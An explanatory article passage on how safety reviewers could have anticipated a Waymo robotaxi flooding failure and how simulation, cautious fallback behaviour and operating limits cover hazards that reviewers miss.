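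Reviewers might have found this in advance if the fleet had already driven through shallower water on a fast road. Because the software could detect flooding, an engineer could have searched the logs for times a car detected possible flood water and drove on. The clips might have looked like successes, with the car slowing, crossing a few centimetres of water and continuing safely. A reviewer would have had to ask what the car would have done in deeper water. Waymo hasn't said whether it had such recordings.

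Engineers could also have found the problem without any recording. Someone had evidently thought of flooding, since the software was built to detect it. If engineers had made a table of every hazard the car can detect, with the required response on each type of road, they would have had to consider when the car must stop for flooding. Simulating a flood on a 40 mph road could then have shown that the car didn't stop.

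Before April, though, reviewers would have had thousands of plausible questions to ask, with no sign that the one about the flood deserved attention first. The recall report also leaves the cause blank. The designers may have worried that a car stopped on a fast road would be hit from behind. If so, reviewers would have had to challenge a deliberate choice, which is harder than spotting an error.

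As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and used weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing a final remedy in May. Forecasting did not prevent failures when heavy rain hit the San Francisco Bay Area on November 18. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. One robotaxi still blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through the water.

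### What can cover the rest

Human review doesn't have to cover everything if simulation, cautious driving and limits on where the car drives can cover part of what reviewers miss. Each of these safeguards still depends to some extent on someone having imagined the problem.

Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road. DNV, a company that assesses safety, gives the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances nothing happens, so nearly all random tests cover safe cases. Suppose the front car brakes hard at a dangerously short distance in 1 of every 100,000 drives. Engineers can simulate that case alone, and if 20% of the runs end in a collision, they can estimate the overall rate as 0.2 ÷ 100,000, or 2 per million drives. Random simulation would need about 500,000 runs to produce one such collision.

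Software can also search for the dangerous cases. Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, has a tool called BreakPoint that tries to make its driving system fail in simulation. Kodiak also raises its risk estimates where evidence is missing, which pushes its engineers towards situations they have barely tested. A search in simulation may find that low sun, a wet road and a turning cyclist together cause a failure, even if nobody had thought of that combination. But it can only combine conditions that someone has built into the simulator, so it won't find failures caused by floods if the simulator has no standing water.

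Cautious fallback behaviour depends less on imagining strange objects in advance, because a car that slows, stops or asks for help whenever a scene looks unfamiliar doesn't need a separate rule for each one. But the car has to notice that the scene is unfamiliar, a problem that Koopman considers far from solved. He adds that remote help works only if the remote assistant understands the scene, has enough time and control to resolve it, and avoids mistakes that the car can't correct.

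Noticing a hazard isn't enough either. On the flooded road, the car noticed the water and slowed down, but that was the wrong kind of caution. Stopping can also be dangerous on a freeway, or block an ambulance at a junction. And many cars may need help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars. If a storm or power cut had stopped a tenth of the fleet, each assistant would have had about four cars waiting.

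Limiting where and when a car drives can prevent failures that nobody has imagined. While Waymo keeps its cars off freeways, for example, they can't have any kind of failure there. But the cars also can't provide service outside the limits, and the protection ends when the limits are lifted.

Someone also has to choose the limit and know when a car is about to cross it. Madala and Do describe a car that wasn't trained for snow, because its region seldom gets any, and then encounters an unexpected snowfall. Narrow limits fail especially easily. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6, 2026, to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, but three more robotaxis entered closed lanes a few days later. A limit that keeps cars off freeways altogether doesn't require anyone to know which lanes are closed.

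Combining the three measures helps most when they miss different things. Suppose each would deal with 80% of 1,000 situations that reviewers have never seen. If their misses were independent, about eight situations would get past all three. But if 50 of the 1,000 are missing from the simulator, are classified by the car as ordinary, and occur on permitted roads in permitted weather, at least 50 will get through. A burst water main that floods a city street on a dry day could be one of them, if the car classifies the water as a wet road.
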